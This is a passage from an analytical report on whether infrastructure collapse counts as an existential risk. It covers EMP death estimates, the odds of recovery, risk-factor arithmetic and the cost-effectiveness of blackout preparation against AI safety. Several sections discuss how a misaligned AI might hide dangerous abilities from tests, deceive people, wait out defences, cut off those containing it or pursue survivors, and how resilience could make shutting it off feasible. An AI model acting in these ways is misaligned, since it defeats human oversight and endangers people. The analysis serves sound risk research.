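The example supports their point about disruption better than it supports the word "catastrophic". Most flights resumed within about a week, and hardly anyone died. Ships that can't use the Strait of Malacca can take longer routes through Indonesia. An eruption at a pinch point seems more dangerous during another crisis. If a solar storm had already destroyed transformers in Europe, for instance, an eruption that stopped ships from leaving South Korea could delay the replacements by months.

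### Would 90% of Americans die?

Campaigners for a stronger grid often say that a year without power would kill 90% of Americans. The earliest source seems to be a hearing in Congress on 10 July 2008, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication, in which a pulse destroys the country's infrastructure and 90% of the population is dead a year later. He asked William Graham, chairman of a commission Congress had set up to study the threat, whether this was realistic.

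Graham replied that it was "in the correct range". He admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't produce their own food. He reasoned that 10% of the population, or 30 million people, was probably about as many as could survive in a mostly rural economy.

The claim became firmer as people repeated it. In *The EMP Threat*, a statement to Congress, Pry (2015) wrote that a nuclear pulse or a great solar storm could kill up to nine out of ten Americans. TheBlaze's *For the record understanding the threat of EMP* (2016) presented 90%, or nearly 300 million people, as the commission's own estimate. But Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, had described its estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. The 2019 review found no published model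 behind the 90% figure. It also says that Graham's testimony gave no estimate of deaths, which isn't quite right, since he endorsed Bartlett's figure in 2008.

Graham's reasoning is weak because it depends on which year he compares with the present. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 but 76 million in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity. Applying the same reasoning to 1900 implies that 78% of today's Americans would die. The population had not reached the most the land could feed in either year.

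A rough calculation suggests that lower food production alone wouldn't kill 90% of Americans. One person can get about 2,500 calories a day from 250 kilograms of maize a year, so 345 million people would need about 86 million tonnes. American farmers usually harvest more than 380 million tonnes. If they lost 48% of that, the average maize loss Moersdorf and colleagues predict once stocks run out, they would still have more than twice what the population needed. People couldn't stay healthy on maize alone, and the calculation ignores the shortage of seed, but it shows that the main difficulty would be getting food to people.

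That difficulty could still kill a huge number of people. Americans in 1900 had horses, wells and hand tools, which few have now, and Graham agreed that an average city holds about three days' food. If nobody restored any power for a year and no help came from abroad, tens of millions could plausibly die. Wood's estimate, though very vague, is therefore easier to defend than Graham's ninety per cent, which is best treated as one man's guess about the plot of a novel.

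### From one country to the rest of the world

Even if the guess were right, about 310 million Americans would die, or 3.7% of humanity. Another 520 million people would have to die elsewhere to reach the threshold.

The failure could affect other countries through food exports. The United States exports roughly 140 million tonnes of maize, wheat and soybeans a year, which contain enough calories for more than half a billion people. That is close to the missing 520 million, but losing the exports would kill fewer people than they could feed. Animals eat much of what is exported, and the total is only about 4% of the world's cereals and soybeans, so other countries could replace it by feeding less to livestock.

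Governments might instead panic and copy one another's export bans, as Moersdorf and colleagues warn. People in poor importing countries could then starve while the world still had enough food for everyone. Lost trade in fertiliser would also make the next harvests smaller. Whether this killed tens or hundreds of millions would depend largely on what governments did in the first few months.

War could spread the failure faster. If the blackout came from a nuclear explosion, the American government might retaliate. Graham told Congress that the country's missiles and their communications were designed to withstand an electromagnetic pulse. Smoke from burning cities could then darken the sky and ruin harvests on several continents. The deaths might easily pass 830 million, but the war would have caused most of them.

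Governments would have no reason to retaliate after a solar storm, provided that they understood what had happened. In May 1967, a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars, and some officers suspected Soviet jamming until forecasters told them about the solar activity.

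## Does infrastructure collapse count as an existential risk?

Infrastructure collapse would be an existential catastrophe in itself only if the survivors could never rebuild, and they probably could. The stronger case is that fragile infrastructure makes other existential catastrophes more likely. People who argue about this often mean different things by "counts", and some also disagree about whether losing modern technology permanently would be nearly as bad as extinction.

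### Four things "counts" could mean

Kasirzadeh notes that researchers use "risk" to mean an unwanted event, its cause or its probability. Calling infrastructure collapse an existential risk could therefore mean that the collapse would itself be a terrible outcome or that it could cause one. It could do so in several ways, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
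|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the failure starts the catastrophe | A software fault blacks out several continents, and nobody ever rebuilds | Support for every step from the fault to a permanent loss |
| Amplifier: the failure makes another hazard worse | A pandemic keeps staff away from power stations and water plants | A comparison of the same pandemic with and without the failure |
| Route: an agent acts through infrastructure | A misaligned AI cuts off the people who are trying to contain it | Signs that the AI could do this, and that it couldn't succeed another way |
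| End state: the lasting loss is itself the catastrophe | Survivors never restore industry or long-distance trade | Reasons why they couldn't rebuild, however long they had |

The trigger claim is the hardest to establish, because it usually includes the end-state claim. The amplifier claim is much easier to establish, because it doesn't require showing that a blackout could end civilisation by itself. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe if essential services keep working and a 3% chance if they fail. If they fail in half of such pandemics, the average chance is 2%, and keeping them running would halve it to 1%.

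The same disaster can also appear under several headings. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures end in existential catastrophe. In two of those 100, infrastructure fails without any other disaster and nobody rebuilds it. In another 20, it fails during a war or a pandemic, and in another 30, an AI attacks power and communications. A writer could correctly say either that infrastructure failure triggers two catastrophes in every 1,000 futures or that it plays a part in 52. But adding the 30 AI attacks to a separate estimate for AI takeover would count them twice.

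Neither figure shows how many catastrophes better infrastructure would prevent. In most of the 30 futures the AI might find another way to win, and some of the wars might be unsurvivable even if infrastructure kept working. If better infrastructure prevented ten of the 52 catastrophes, it would cut the total risk from 10% to 9%.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

Extinction would be permanent, but it is extraordinarily difficult to cause. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was the first author of a 2025 study of whether AI could cause it, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, which also included an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could kill everyone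 through nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try to.

They concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough, even if an AI could launch all 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries own. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

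Pathogens looked more dangerous, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. At that death rate, a town of 10,000 people would have one survivor on average and a city of five million would have 500, so many survivors would first have to find one another. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but an AI would still have to deal with communities that had cut themselves off.

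Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and be able to carry on after people stopped supporting it. The last is necessary because some people would survive the first attack, and the AI would have to go after them. He adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

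There are two reasons to doubt that an infrastructure failure could kill everyone. An unintended failure involves no agent that could pursue the survivors, and it would do less harm to the people who depend on infrastructure least. More than 600 million people already live without electricity. They have no power supply to lose in a blackout, although it could still disrupt the imported food or medicine that many of them buy.

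The study doesn't rule out extinction after a takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in control would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. That seems right, but humanity's permanent loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe. Vermeer's team also deliberately left out societal collapse, so their work doesn't show whether survivors could rebuild.

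### The case for recovery

Survivors of an infrastructure collapse would probably be spread across several continents. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord says that our species lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years. A change in the climate there might have threatened everyone then. Today people live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crops.

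Ord also argues from humanity's long survival that the natural risk of extinction must be below roughly one in 2,000 per century. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, as our species has, would be about two in a billion. That record is good evidence that people can survive without industry, but it is less reassuring for city dwellers who can't hunt or farm, because it comes from people who had never relied on industry.

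Some islands might be able to feed themselves even after a nuclear war. *Islands, nuclear winter and trade disruption*, a summary on the EA Forum, describes a study that reduced each island's food production per person by the losses that climate and crop models predict, then excluded islands left with less than 2,200 calories per person per day. An island that normally produced 4,500 calories per person a day would pass after losing half its harvest. A worldwide blackout wouldn't block sunlight, so more islands should pass the same test, though they would lose fertiliser and machinery.

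Unlike a nuclear war, a blackout would leave most buildings, tools and books intact, and large amounts of refined metal. Cities have recovered quickly from much worse physical damage. In Hiroshima, engineers restored power to part of the city the day after the atomic bomb, and some trams ran again within three days. But the rest of Japan could send workers and materials, just as the American mainland could help Puerto Rico. In a worldwide collapse, there might be nobody to send help.

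Older history offers mixed evidence on whether survivors could rebuild. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who lost it could probably start again. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, which is too little evidence to tell whether it was likely or lucky. Survivors would have the advantage of knowing it was possible, though, and could take apart the machines around them to see how they worked.

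Survivors could also use knowledge and supplies stored before the collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, with one number for how fully they recover and another for how long it takes. People can improve both by preparing, for example with "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, already holds more than a million seed samples. When war cut off a gene bank near Aleppo, its scientists withdrew seeds from Svalbard in 2015 and grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco.

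That rescue depended on aircraft, phones and scientists who knew what they had stored. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* raises the possibility that survivors would not know about such stores, or would need a long time to interpret them. A guide to making penicillin would be of little use if survivors couldn't read its language, and hardly anyone could make much use of a guide to making computer chips.

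### How long is too long?

Survivors wouldn't need to recover quickly, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that they needn't recreate today's institutions or technologies either. What matters is whether they could still build a civilisation with a viable future before they died out. Let a be the chance that they do so in any given century, and b the chance that they die out first in that century. If neither chance changes over time, the chance that they eventually recover is

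r = a / (a + b)

Suppose that b is 0.05% per century, Ord's upper limit for natural extinction. If rebuilding takes 10,000 years on average, then a is 1% per century and r is about 95%. Under Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, with α set at 50%, a collapse is existential only if r is below 50%. At this value of b, rebuilding would have to take more than 200,000 years on average. With α at 90%, it would have to take more than 1.8 million years.

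This calculation makes recovery likely because it assumes that obstacles only delay rebuilding, and humanity could survive for a very long time in the meantime. If an obstacle made rebuilding impossible, a would be zero and so would r. Pessimists therefore need to show either that some obstacle would last indefinitely or that survivors would face much greater dangers than people did before industrialisation. If both a and b were 1% per century, for instance, the chance of recovery would be only 50%.

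### The case against recovery

A shortage of fuel is one possible obstacle to rebuilding industry after a collapse. Britain's early factories used coal that could be reached with simple tools, but people have since extracted much of the world's most accessible coal and oil. Survivors who knew how a steam engine worked might still have little fuel for it.

Even so, a lot of coal remains in open pits, and some Brazilian ironworks still use charcoal instead. Survivors could also repair hydroelectric dams and melt scrap metal, which takes less energy than extracting metal from ore. They would have fewer options if the collapse came after another century of mining. For now, a shortage of fuel seems more likely to delay industrial recovery than to prevent it.

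Weapons and hazardous sites could make the waiting period more dangerous. Survivors might fight over food with weapons that armies left behind, possibly including nuclear ones. The nuclear danger would be greatest in the early years, because most modern warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by about half every 12 years. Unless someone replaced the tritium, many warheads would become unreliable within decades.

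A long blackout could also cause many nuclear accidents. The world has more than 400 working reactors, whose fuel needs cooling long after they shut down, and they could melt down if their backup generators ran out of diesel. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors melted down after a tsunami disabled the backup generators. Many such accidents could ruin large areas of farmland, but people kept farming most of Ukraine after Chernobyl, so even dozens would probably leave large parts of the world habitable.

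Politics could make recovery less valuable. Whoever controlled the remaining grain and fuel might gain great power over everyone else, and the first region to rebuild its industry might conquer the others. If w is the average value of a recovered future as a fraction of the value we can expect today, the expected value of the future after a collapse is r × w. If r is 90% and w is 50%, the result is 45%, a loss of 55%. With α at 50%, the collapse would be existential even though survivors would probably rebuild. With α at 90%, it would not be.

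Desperate people sometimes accept tyrants, but this argument also requires the new order to stay bad for a very long time. Without working communications, no ruler could easily control the whole world. The recovered society might also be better than ours, if people learned from the collapse. Nobody has good evidence about which outcome is more likely.

Repeated shocks may be a more serious worry, because a society that recovers can collapse again. The EA Forum post *What is existential security?* explains Ord's idea of "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

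Suppose that every industrial civilisation has a 40% chance of reaching existential security, a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and a 50% chance of a collapse from which survivors rebuild and face the same odds again. The chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. The recoverable collapses double the 10% risk of a single attempt, although none of them is itself an existential catastrophe.

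The odds might change after each collapse, because survivors could become more careful or have fewer resources. If each collapse permanently destroyed 10% of the remaining resources needed to rebuild, less than half would be left after seven. A series of disasters could then lead to permanent collapse, even if people could have recovered from any one of them. This is somewhat like the accumulative hypothesis, but over thousands of years.

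None of these obstacles clearly makes recovery impossible. Together they are a good reason to doubt estimates that put the chance of recovery close to 100%, particularly if a nuclear war caused the collapse and left fewer people, poorer soil and less trust. They are a weaker reason to expect a blackout to end civilisation permanently, since survivors would still have most of the old world's materials.

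### Measuring a risk factor

A collapse that people could recover from might still be a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, restating Ord's definition, say a risk factor can be something that makes people less able to respond to a catastrophe. For instance, a country without power might struggle to develop a vaccine. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* also defines the opposite, a "security factor", which lowers the probability of existential catastrophe.

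Ord measures a risk factor by comparing the probability of existential catastrophe when the factor is at its worst with the probability when it is at its best:

size of factor = P(catastrophe | worst) − P(catastrophe | best)

Suppose that the probability of existential catastrophe this century is 14% with infrastructure at its worst, 10% with infrastructure as it is now and 9% with infrastructure at its best. Infrastructure's total effect is then 5 percentage points, but improving it from its present state could lower the risk by only 1 point. The other 4 points are the risk that would be added if infrastructure declined from its present state to its worst. An advocate who cited all 5 points as the benefit of new investment would exaggerate it fivefold.

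Suppose that moving from today's infrastructure to the best possible would reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If the benefit was proportional, getting a fifth of the way there would remove 0.2 points. That is twice as much as completely eliminating a direct risk, such as a particular natural hazard, that had a 0.1% chance of causing existential catastrophe. A risk factor can therefore matter more than a small direct risk, even if it could never end civilisation by itself.

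This doesn't mean that infrastructure matters more than the largest direct risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. Reducing that risk by a tenth would also remove one percentage point.

The measure depends on what "worst" means. If it means that nobody ever has electricity again, it already includes permanent collapse, so the factor will look enormous by definition. If it means a few more blackouts each year, the factor might be tiny. A useful estimate would have to specify both extremes, for example in terms of how much of the world could lose power and for how long.

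Factors also overlap. If a catastrophe happens only when a war hits a fragile grid, either preventing the war or strengthening the grid would avert it, so the catastrophe counts towards the size of both factors. The sizes of separate factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk. Comparing countries that have good infrastructure with countries that don't would also be misleading, because the first group may have better governments too. The calculation has to change only the infrastructure.

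Better infrastructure might even increase existential risk. A more reliable grid would keep hospitals open, but it would also power the computers on which someone might train a dangerous AI. Researchers have to show that the benefits outweigh the added risk before concluding that better infrastructure reduces existential risk overall. The benefits seem obviously larger for batteries at water plants, but less obviously so for a large expansion of the whole grid.

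*A critique of The Precipice* praises the treatment of risk factors in Ord's chapter on comparing risks but says it is hard to combine with his other ways of ranking dangers. It imagines one person who ranks AI first because its probability is highest, and another who ranks nuclear war first partly because it could leave humanity more vulnerable to other risks. It asks how anyone could settle their dispute without choosing the method that favours their own view.

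Ord's measure partly addresses this, because it puts both effects in the same unit. If nuclear war had a 1% chance of causing existential catastrophe directly and added 2 percentage points by making other catastrophes more likely, its total would be 3 points, which one could compare with the figure for AI. But the reviewers also doubt the figures. They say there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and nobody can check a forecast of existential catastrophe against a record of previous ones.

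Their doubt applies strongly to the invented example, in which the whole benefit is the difference between 10% and 9%. If each figure were a separate guess that could be wrong by several percentage points, the difference would mean very little. It makes more sense to estimate the difference directly, by asking which catastrophes depend on failed services and how often better services would prevent them. Even then, researchers may learn the direction of the effect long before its size.

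### When the definition decides the answer

Whether infrastructure collapse counts as an existential risk depends on the definition, as two imaginary disasters show. In the first, a worldwide blackout kills three billion people, but survivors rebuild industry within 500 years. In the second, a slower collapse kills 300 million people, and the survivors' descendants live as farmers until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

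| Definition | Three billion deaths, then recovery | 300 million deaths, no return to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Not existential | Not existential until the last people die |
| Permanent loss of most potential | Not existential if recovery is complete | Existential if most of our potential depends on industry |
| Loss of most expected value | Probably not existential | Depends on how good a farming future would be |
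| Death of 10% of humanity | A global catastrophe | Below the threshold, at 3.6% |

The blackout kills ten times as many people, yet on the usual definitions only the slower collapse could be existential. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the values behind such verdicts. They argue that much of the field relies on a vision of a vast, technologically advanced future that many people don't share. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from moral arguments about which futures would be worth having.

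The objection applies to the slower collapse. Two people could agree about its causes, the deaths and the chance of recovery, and still judge the outcome differently. One who thinks a world of farmers could be a good one would see a terrible loss of life followed by a decent future, while one who hopes that people will cure most diseases and settle other planets would think almost everything had been lost.

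Defenders can fairly reply that Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential and leaves what that includes to moral argument, so it doesn't require anyone to settle other planets. They can also say that restricting the category to extinction would leave out too much. Greaves notes that people who study these risks are at least equally concerned about outcomes that would be similarly bad without killing everyone, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

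These replies show that the definition doesn't work only for one vision of the future. They also confirm that deciding whether a permanent return to farming is existential requires a value judgement. Cremer and Kemp are right that researchers should make that judgement openly, but the definition's defenders are also right that researchers would still have to make it if they dropped the word "existential".

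A more technical dispute is whether to judge a disaster by the value humanity eventually loses or by the loss expected at the time. On the first approach, which Greaves considers, people who had just lived through the blackout couldn't know whether it was existential, because that would depend on what their descendants did centuries later. Using expected value, they could at least make a judgement then.

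Using expected value has its own difficulty, because a worldwide collapse might also reveal that governments had been far less competent than anyone thought. That would make the future look worse, even though the collapse hadn't caused the incompetence. Greaves therefore tentatively recommends a method called "imaging", in which we consider how the world as we now believe it to be would change if the collapse happened. She admits that her argument for this isn't conclusive. For infrastructure, the method has the advantage of separating the harm a failure would cause from the bad news it would bring.

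A minister who heard only that the blackout with three billion deaths was "not existential" might still conclude that it was not urgent. Researchers could avoid this by reporting the expected deaths and the chance of recovery separately, so that the minister could decide how much weight to give each.

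## How would the systemic framing change priorities?

People who accept the systemic framing would spend more on keeping essential services running and restoring them after any kind of failure, while those who accept the agent-centred framing would put more into work on the AI systems themselves. A few measures serve both aims, mainly those that let people manage without a network for a while. If misaligned AI is anywhere near as dangerous as Carlsmith or Ord believes, reducing that risk deserves more money in total than preparing for infrastructure failure. But hardly anyone has prepared for a worldwide blackout, so the first few million dollars spent on that might do an unusual amount of good.

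### What each framing would do first

Someone who expects catastrophe from a misaligned AI would start with alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. They would also pay independent evaluators to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and support limits on development, such as requiring a company to stop training a model it can't show how to contain. These measures would do little to reduce the damage from a solar storm.

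Someone who expects catastrophe from connected systems would buy spare transformers and train staff to run a water plant by hand. They would want networks that engineers can divide quickly, so that a failure in one region doesn't spread to others. They would store food, set up radios that work without the phone network, and try to keep a country's hospitals from all depending on the same software company.

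These programmes have to change the behaviour of very different numbers of people. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) sort extinction risks partly by how many people it takes to cause them, with a rough boundary between smaller and larger groups somewhere from 100,000 to a million people. They mention advanced AI as a possible "unseen" risk, in which a fairly small group causes harm that it didn't foresee. Fragile infrastructure fits better into their classes for larger groups. It is a "latent" risk if people don't know about the harm, as was the case with asbestos for many years, and a "commons" risk if they know but nobody wants to be the only one paying to stop it.

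A government could send inspectors to every company that trains the most advanced models. It couldn't inspect every company that has ever cut its spare capacity, so it would have to rely on general standards, insurance and taxes. In both cases blame can backfire. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that holding people responsible for creating or hiding a danger helps prevent it, but warn that fear of blame often leads people to conceal it.

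| Measure | Against a failure nobody intended | Against a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Little effect, unless the failure starts with an AI | Could remove the danger at its source |
| Tests of models before release | Can find faults that many services would share | Can find dangerous abilities, unless the AI hides them |
| Networks that engineers can divide | Keep a cascade in one region | Slow the AI down, unless it is already on both sides |
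| Staff who can work by hand | Keep services going when software fails | Let people switch off an AI that runs the service |
| Varied suppliers of AI | Fewer services fail together | Each model controls less, but more models could go wrong |
| Food stores and independent radios | Keep people alive and informed | Help people to organise, but don't stop the AI |

The systemic and agent-centred framings conflict most clearly over whether to use varied suppliers. Suppose ten services all use one AI model, which has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. There is then a 1% chance that all ten fail together. If they instead use ten separately developed models with the same chance of a flaw, it is almost impossible for all ten to fail, but the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 9.6%. That trade-off is worthwhile if the flaw causes an outage, but very dangerous if the flaw is a harmful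 goal and a single capable AI with that goal is enough for a takeover.

Resilience measures can also conflict. *No Place to Hide* examined which places would cope best with nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and solar storms, and found none that was resilient against all of them. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation helped most often. But an isolated country that escapes a pandemic may struggle to get spare parts afterwards. Australia did well against the widest range of disasters, but it would still need other countries to keep trading with it.

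### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the path to extinction into three stages. Something has to start a catastrophe, the catastrophe has to become global, and then it has to kill everyone or prevent a long-term recovery. The probability of extinction by any one path is therefore

P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global spread, given a start) × P(extinction, given global spread)

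Prevention lowers the first probability, response the second and resilience the third. "Resilience" has a narrower meaning here than usual, so batteries that stop a blackout from spreading count as response, while seed stores that help survivors farm count as resilience.

The EA Forum's entry *Defense in depth* explains that halving any of the three probabilities, whatever its size, halves the total risk, because the three are multiplied together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore usually recommend splitting a budget between all three layers. Suppose the first halving of any layer costs $1 billion and a second halving of the same layer costs $2 billion. A government that spends $3 billion on one layer cuts the risk to a quarter, while one that spends $1 billion on each layer cuts it to an eighth.

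The advice is less helpful for choosing between two dangers. The figures below are invented.

| Path | Start | Global spread | Extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic failure | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Misaligned AI | 5% | 50% | 90% | 2.25% |

If better food stores and radios halved the last probability for systemic failure, from 5% to 2.5%, they would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk. If the same measures lowered the last probability for a misaligned AI only from 90% to 85%, they would remove another 0.125 points, two and a half times as much. A reduction from 90% to 88% would match the benefit against systemic failure. Most of the value of resilience could therefore come from reducing the risk from misaligned AI, even though it was not designed for that, but if it doesn't hinder a capable agent at all, the whole benefit is 0.05 points.

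On these figures, eliminating systemic failure would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk. Lowering the chance that an AI starts a catastrophe from 5% to 4.75% would remove slightly more. The agent-centred programme does well because of the table's assumption that AI is more than 20 times as dangerous as systemic failure. For a sceptic who put the chance that an AI starts a catastrophe at 0.1%, the improvement from 90% to 85% would remove only 0.0025 points, and the reason to buy the food stores would be to prepare for blackouts.

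The formula also covers only extinction, since Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deliberately leave out other existential catastrophes. Anyone worried about disempowerment would need to replace the last probability with the chance that people never regain control. Nor does the formula count lives saved by preventing or limiting catastrophes short of extinction. Halving the last probability for systemic failure leaves the chance of a global catastrophe at 2%, whereas halving the first cuts it to 1%. Someone mainly concerned about people alive today would therefore put prevention and response well ahead of resilience in this narrow sense.

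The layers may also affect one another when the threat is an agent. An AI that plans ahead might not start anything until it expects to get past every later defence. Better response and resilience could then make it less likely to start, or could only make it wait.

### Could resilience hinder a capable AI?

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues for limiting what a superintelligence could use. He says an intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything is harmless, because it does damage through "peripheral systems" such as weapons, laboratories, power networks and words. Stalin, for example, was able to have a million people killed in two years only because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus.

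People can already misuse these systems, with help from software that is very good at one task. Sotos would therefore restrict the systems first, which would be worthwhile even if nobody built a superintelligence. He notes that the United States has spent decades on safeguards against the unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Many systems that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without similar safeguards.

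He supports his order of priorities with a calculation. Suppose that N people or machines are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any year. The median time civilisation survives, in years, is

T = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a probability of one in a million each, T is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist reduces T by 28 days.

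That result depends almost entirely on the comparison with a single biologist. Sotos also considers a murderous superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that 50,000 people with the necessary skills are a nearer and more likely danger than such a superintelligence. He may be right about biology, but his formula doesn't support that forecast. He also defines existential risk much more loosely than Bostrom or Ord, since he includes any profound loss of technology.

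One objection to limiting peripheral systems is that a superintelligence would find or build others. Sotos accepts that it might invent new ones but argues that this would take time, because even a brilliant plan may require something that doesn't exist yet, such as seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. Until the AI has what it needs, people have a "vulnerability window" in which to stop it. Sotos adds that the more intelligent side doesn't always prevail, since snakes kill about 100,000 people a year.

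People can intervene only if they know there is something to stop. But an AI could behave well throughout the window, or acquire what it needs openly for a plausible reason, as Carlsmith's AI does when it sells useful services. Limits are more likely to work if attempts to get round them are hard to hide. If a grid requires two engineers at a substation to disconnect a city, the AI has to deceive two more people, either of whom might raise the alarm.

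Resilience could also make it easier to switch an AI off. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) mentions in passing that people might deliberately black out the whole world to stop a rogue AI. At present, such a blackout could kill a large share of the people it was meant to save, so no government would readily try it. If most towns could get water and food for several months without electricity, a shutdown would do less harm, and an AI would have more reason to take the possibility seriously. The same is true on a smaller scale of a single port or power company that could operate by hand.

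This would fail against an AI that had its own protected power supply or had persuaded enough people to keep it running, but it is still the best reason to think that preparing for blackouts also helps against a capable agent. In the invented figures above, such preparation would have to lower the AI's chance of final success by only two percentage points to match its benefit against systemic failure. Nobody has measured whether it would, and the effect probably shrinks as AI systems depend less on infrastructure that people maintain.

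*Extinction of the human species* suggests more broadly that a civilisation able to prevent or handle lesser catastrophes would also have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when an extinction-level threat arrived. This is plausible for institutions, such as agencies that practise responding together, but it is harder to see how a stock of spare transformers would help.

### Is preparing for a blackout better value than AI safety?

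Whether a danger is large and whether money spent on it does much good are separate questions. Denkenberger and colleagues tried to answer the second by comparing preparation for a loss of electricity and industry with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people.

They proposed a programme to help people survive after the grid had failed, rather than strengthening the grid itself. The programme would cost about $30 million to $50 million, whereas they estimated that protecting the grid against solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost about $20 billion in the United States and $100 billion worldwide. It includes ten shortwave radio stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers with their own power, which together would cost about $5 million. The receivers could be connected to a laptop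 and printer, and 80% of humanity would live within about 40 kilometres of one, a day's journey without motor transport.

The stations would first announce that there was a plan, then send instructions for making water safe, building wood-burning stoves and converting cars so that animals could pull them. The programme would also pay researchers to test the instructions on untrained people, and governments to plan where city dwellers should go.

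They estimated the benefit with a Monte Carlo model, which calculated the result 32,000 times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input from a range. Model 1 used mostly Denkenberger's own estimates and a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Model 2 used the estimates of Anders Sandberg, who also helped to write *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*.

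Multiplying the average inputs for a worldwide loss of industry gives a rough idea of how the models work.

| Average input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worldwide loss of industry each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years for which the preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 40% | 3% |
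| Long-term potential saved (all four multiplied) | 0.48% | 0.004% |

The final figures differ by a factor of about 130. The largest disagreement is over how much good the programme would do, where the estimates of 40% and 3% differ by a factor of about 13. Sandberg thought the programme would be more likely to succeed if only a tenth of the world's industry failed, because other countries could help, but even then he expected it to prevent only 5% of the loss.

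Both models compare the programme with one more dollar for AGI safety after the field has already spent $3 billion.

| Money spent on preparing for a loss of industry | Model 1: average value compared with AGI safety | Model 1: chance that it is better | Model 2: average value compared with AGI safety | Model 2: chance that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
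| The average dollar in the programme | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last dollar in the programme | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

In Model 2, the average dollar has a 76% chance of doing more good if spent on the programme than on AGI safety, but its average value is only a fifth as high. Both can be true because AGI safety has a small chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose one project always produces 2 units of good, while another produces 1 unit three times out of four and 37 units the rest of the time. The first project does more good 75% of the time, but the second produces 10 units on average, five times as much. Anyone who wants the largest expected benefit should compare the averages, and on Sandberg's figures they would start the programme but stop well before spending all $50 million.

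Denkenberger and colleagues regard the percentages as more robust than the ratios, because rare, extreme results can change the ratios greatly. That is a fair statistical point, but it doesn't make the percentages the right guide to spending when the stakes are so unequal.

The huge value of the next dollar comes largely from the models' assumption that each dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent, so the first dollars count for far more than later ones. Denkenberger and colleagues put direct spending so far at under $100,000. For a $30 million programme, this makes the next dollar worth about 50 times the average one. They acknowledge that people have also spent money, possibly tens of millions of dollars, on relevant work done for other reasons, such as research on low-input farming. If $10 million of that counted as earlier spending, the next dollar would be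 worth only about twice the average.

The estimates of harm are also weak. They come from a poll of an audience that had just heard a presentation on the subject. The poll offered a choice of ranges, the highest of which was 10% to 100% of humanity's future. Half the audience chose that range for a total loss of industry, and the model counted each of those answers as 30%. An average loss of 16% is hard to reconcile with the view that survivors would probably rebuild. If the true figure were 4%, the benefit would be a quarter as large.

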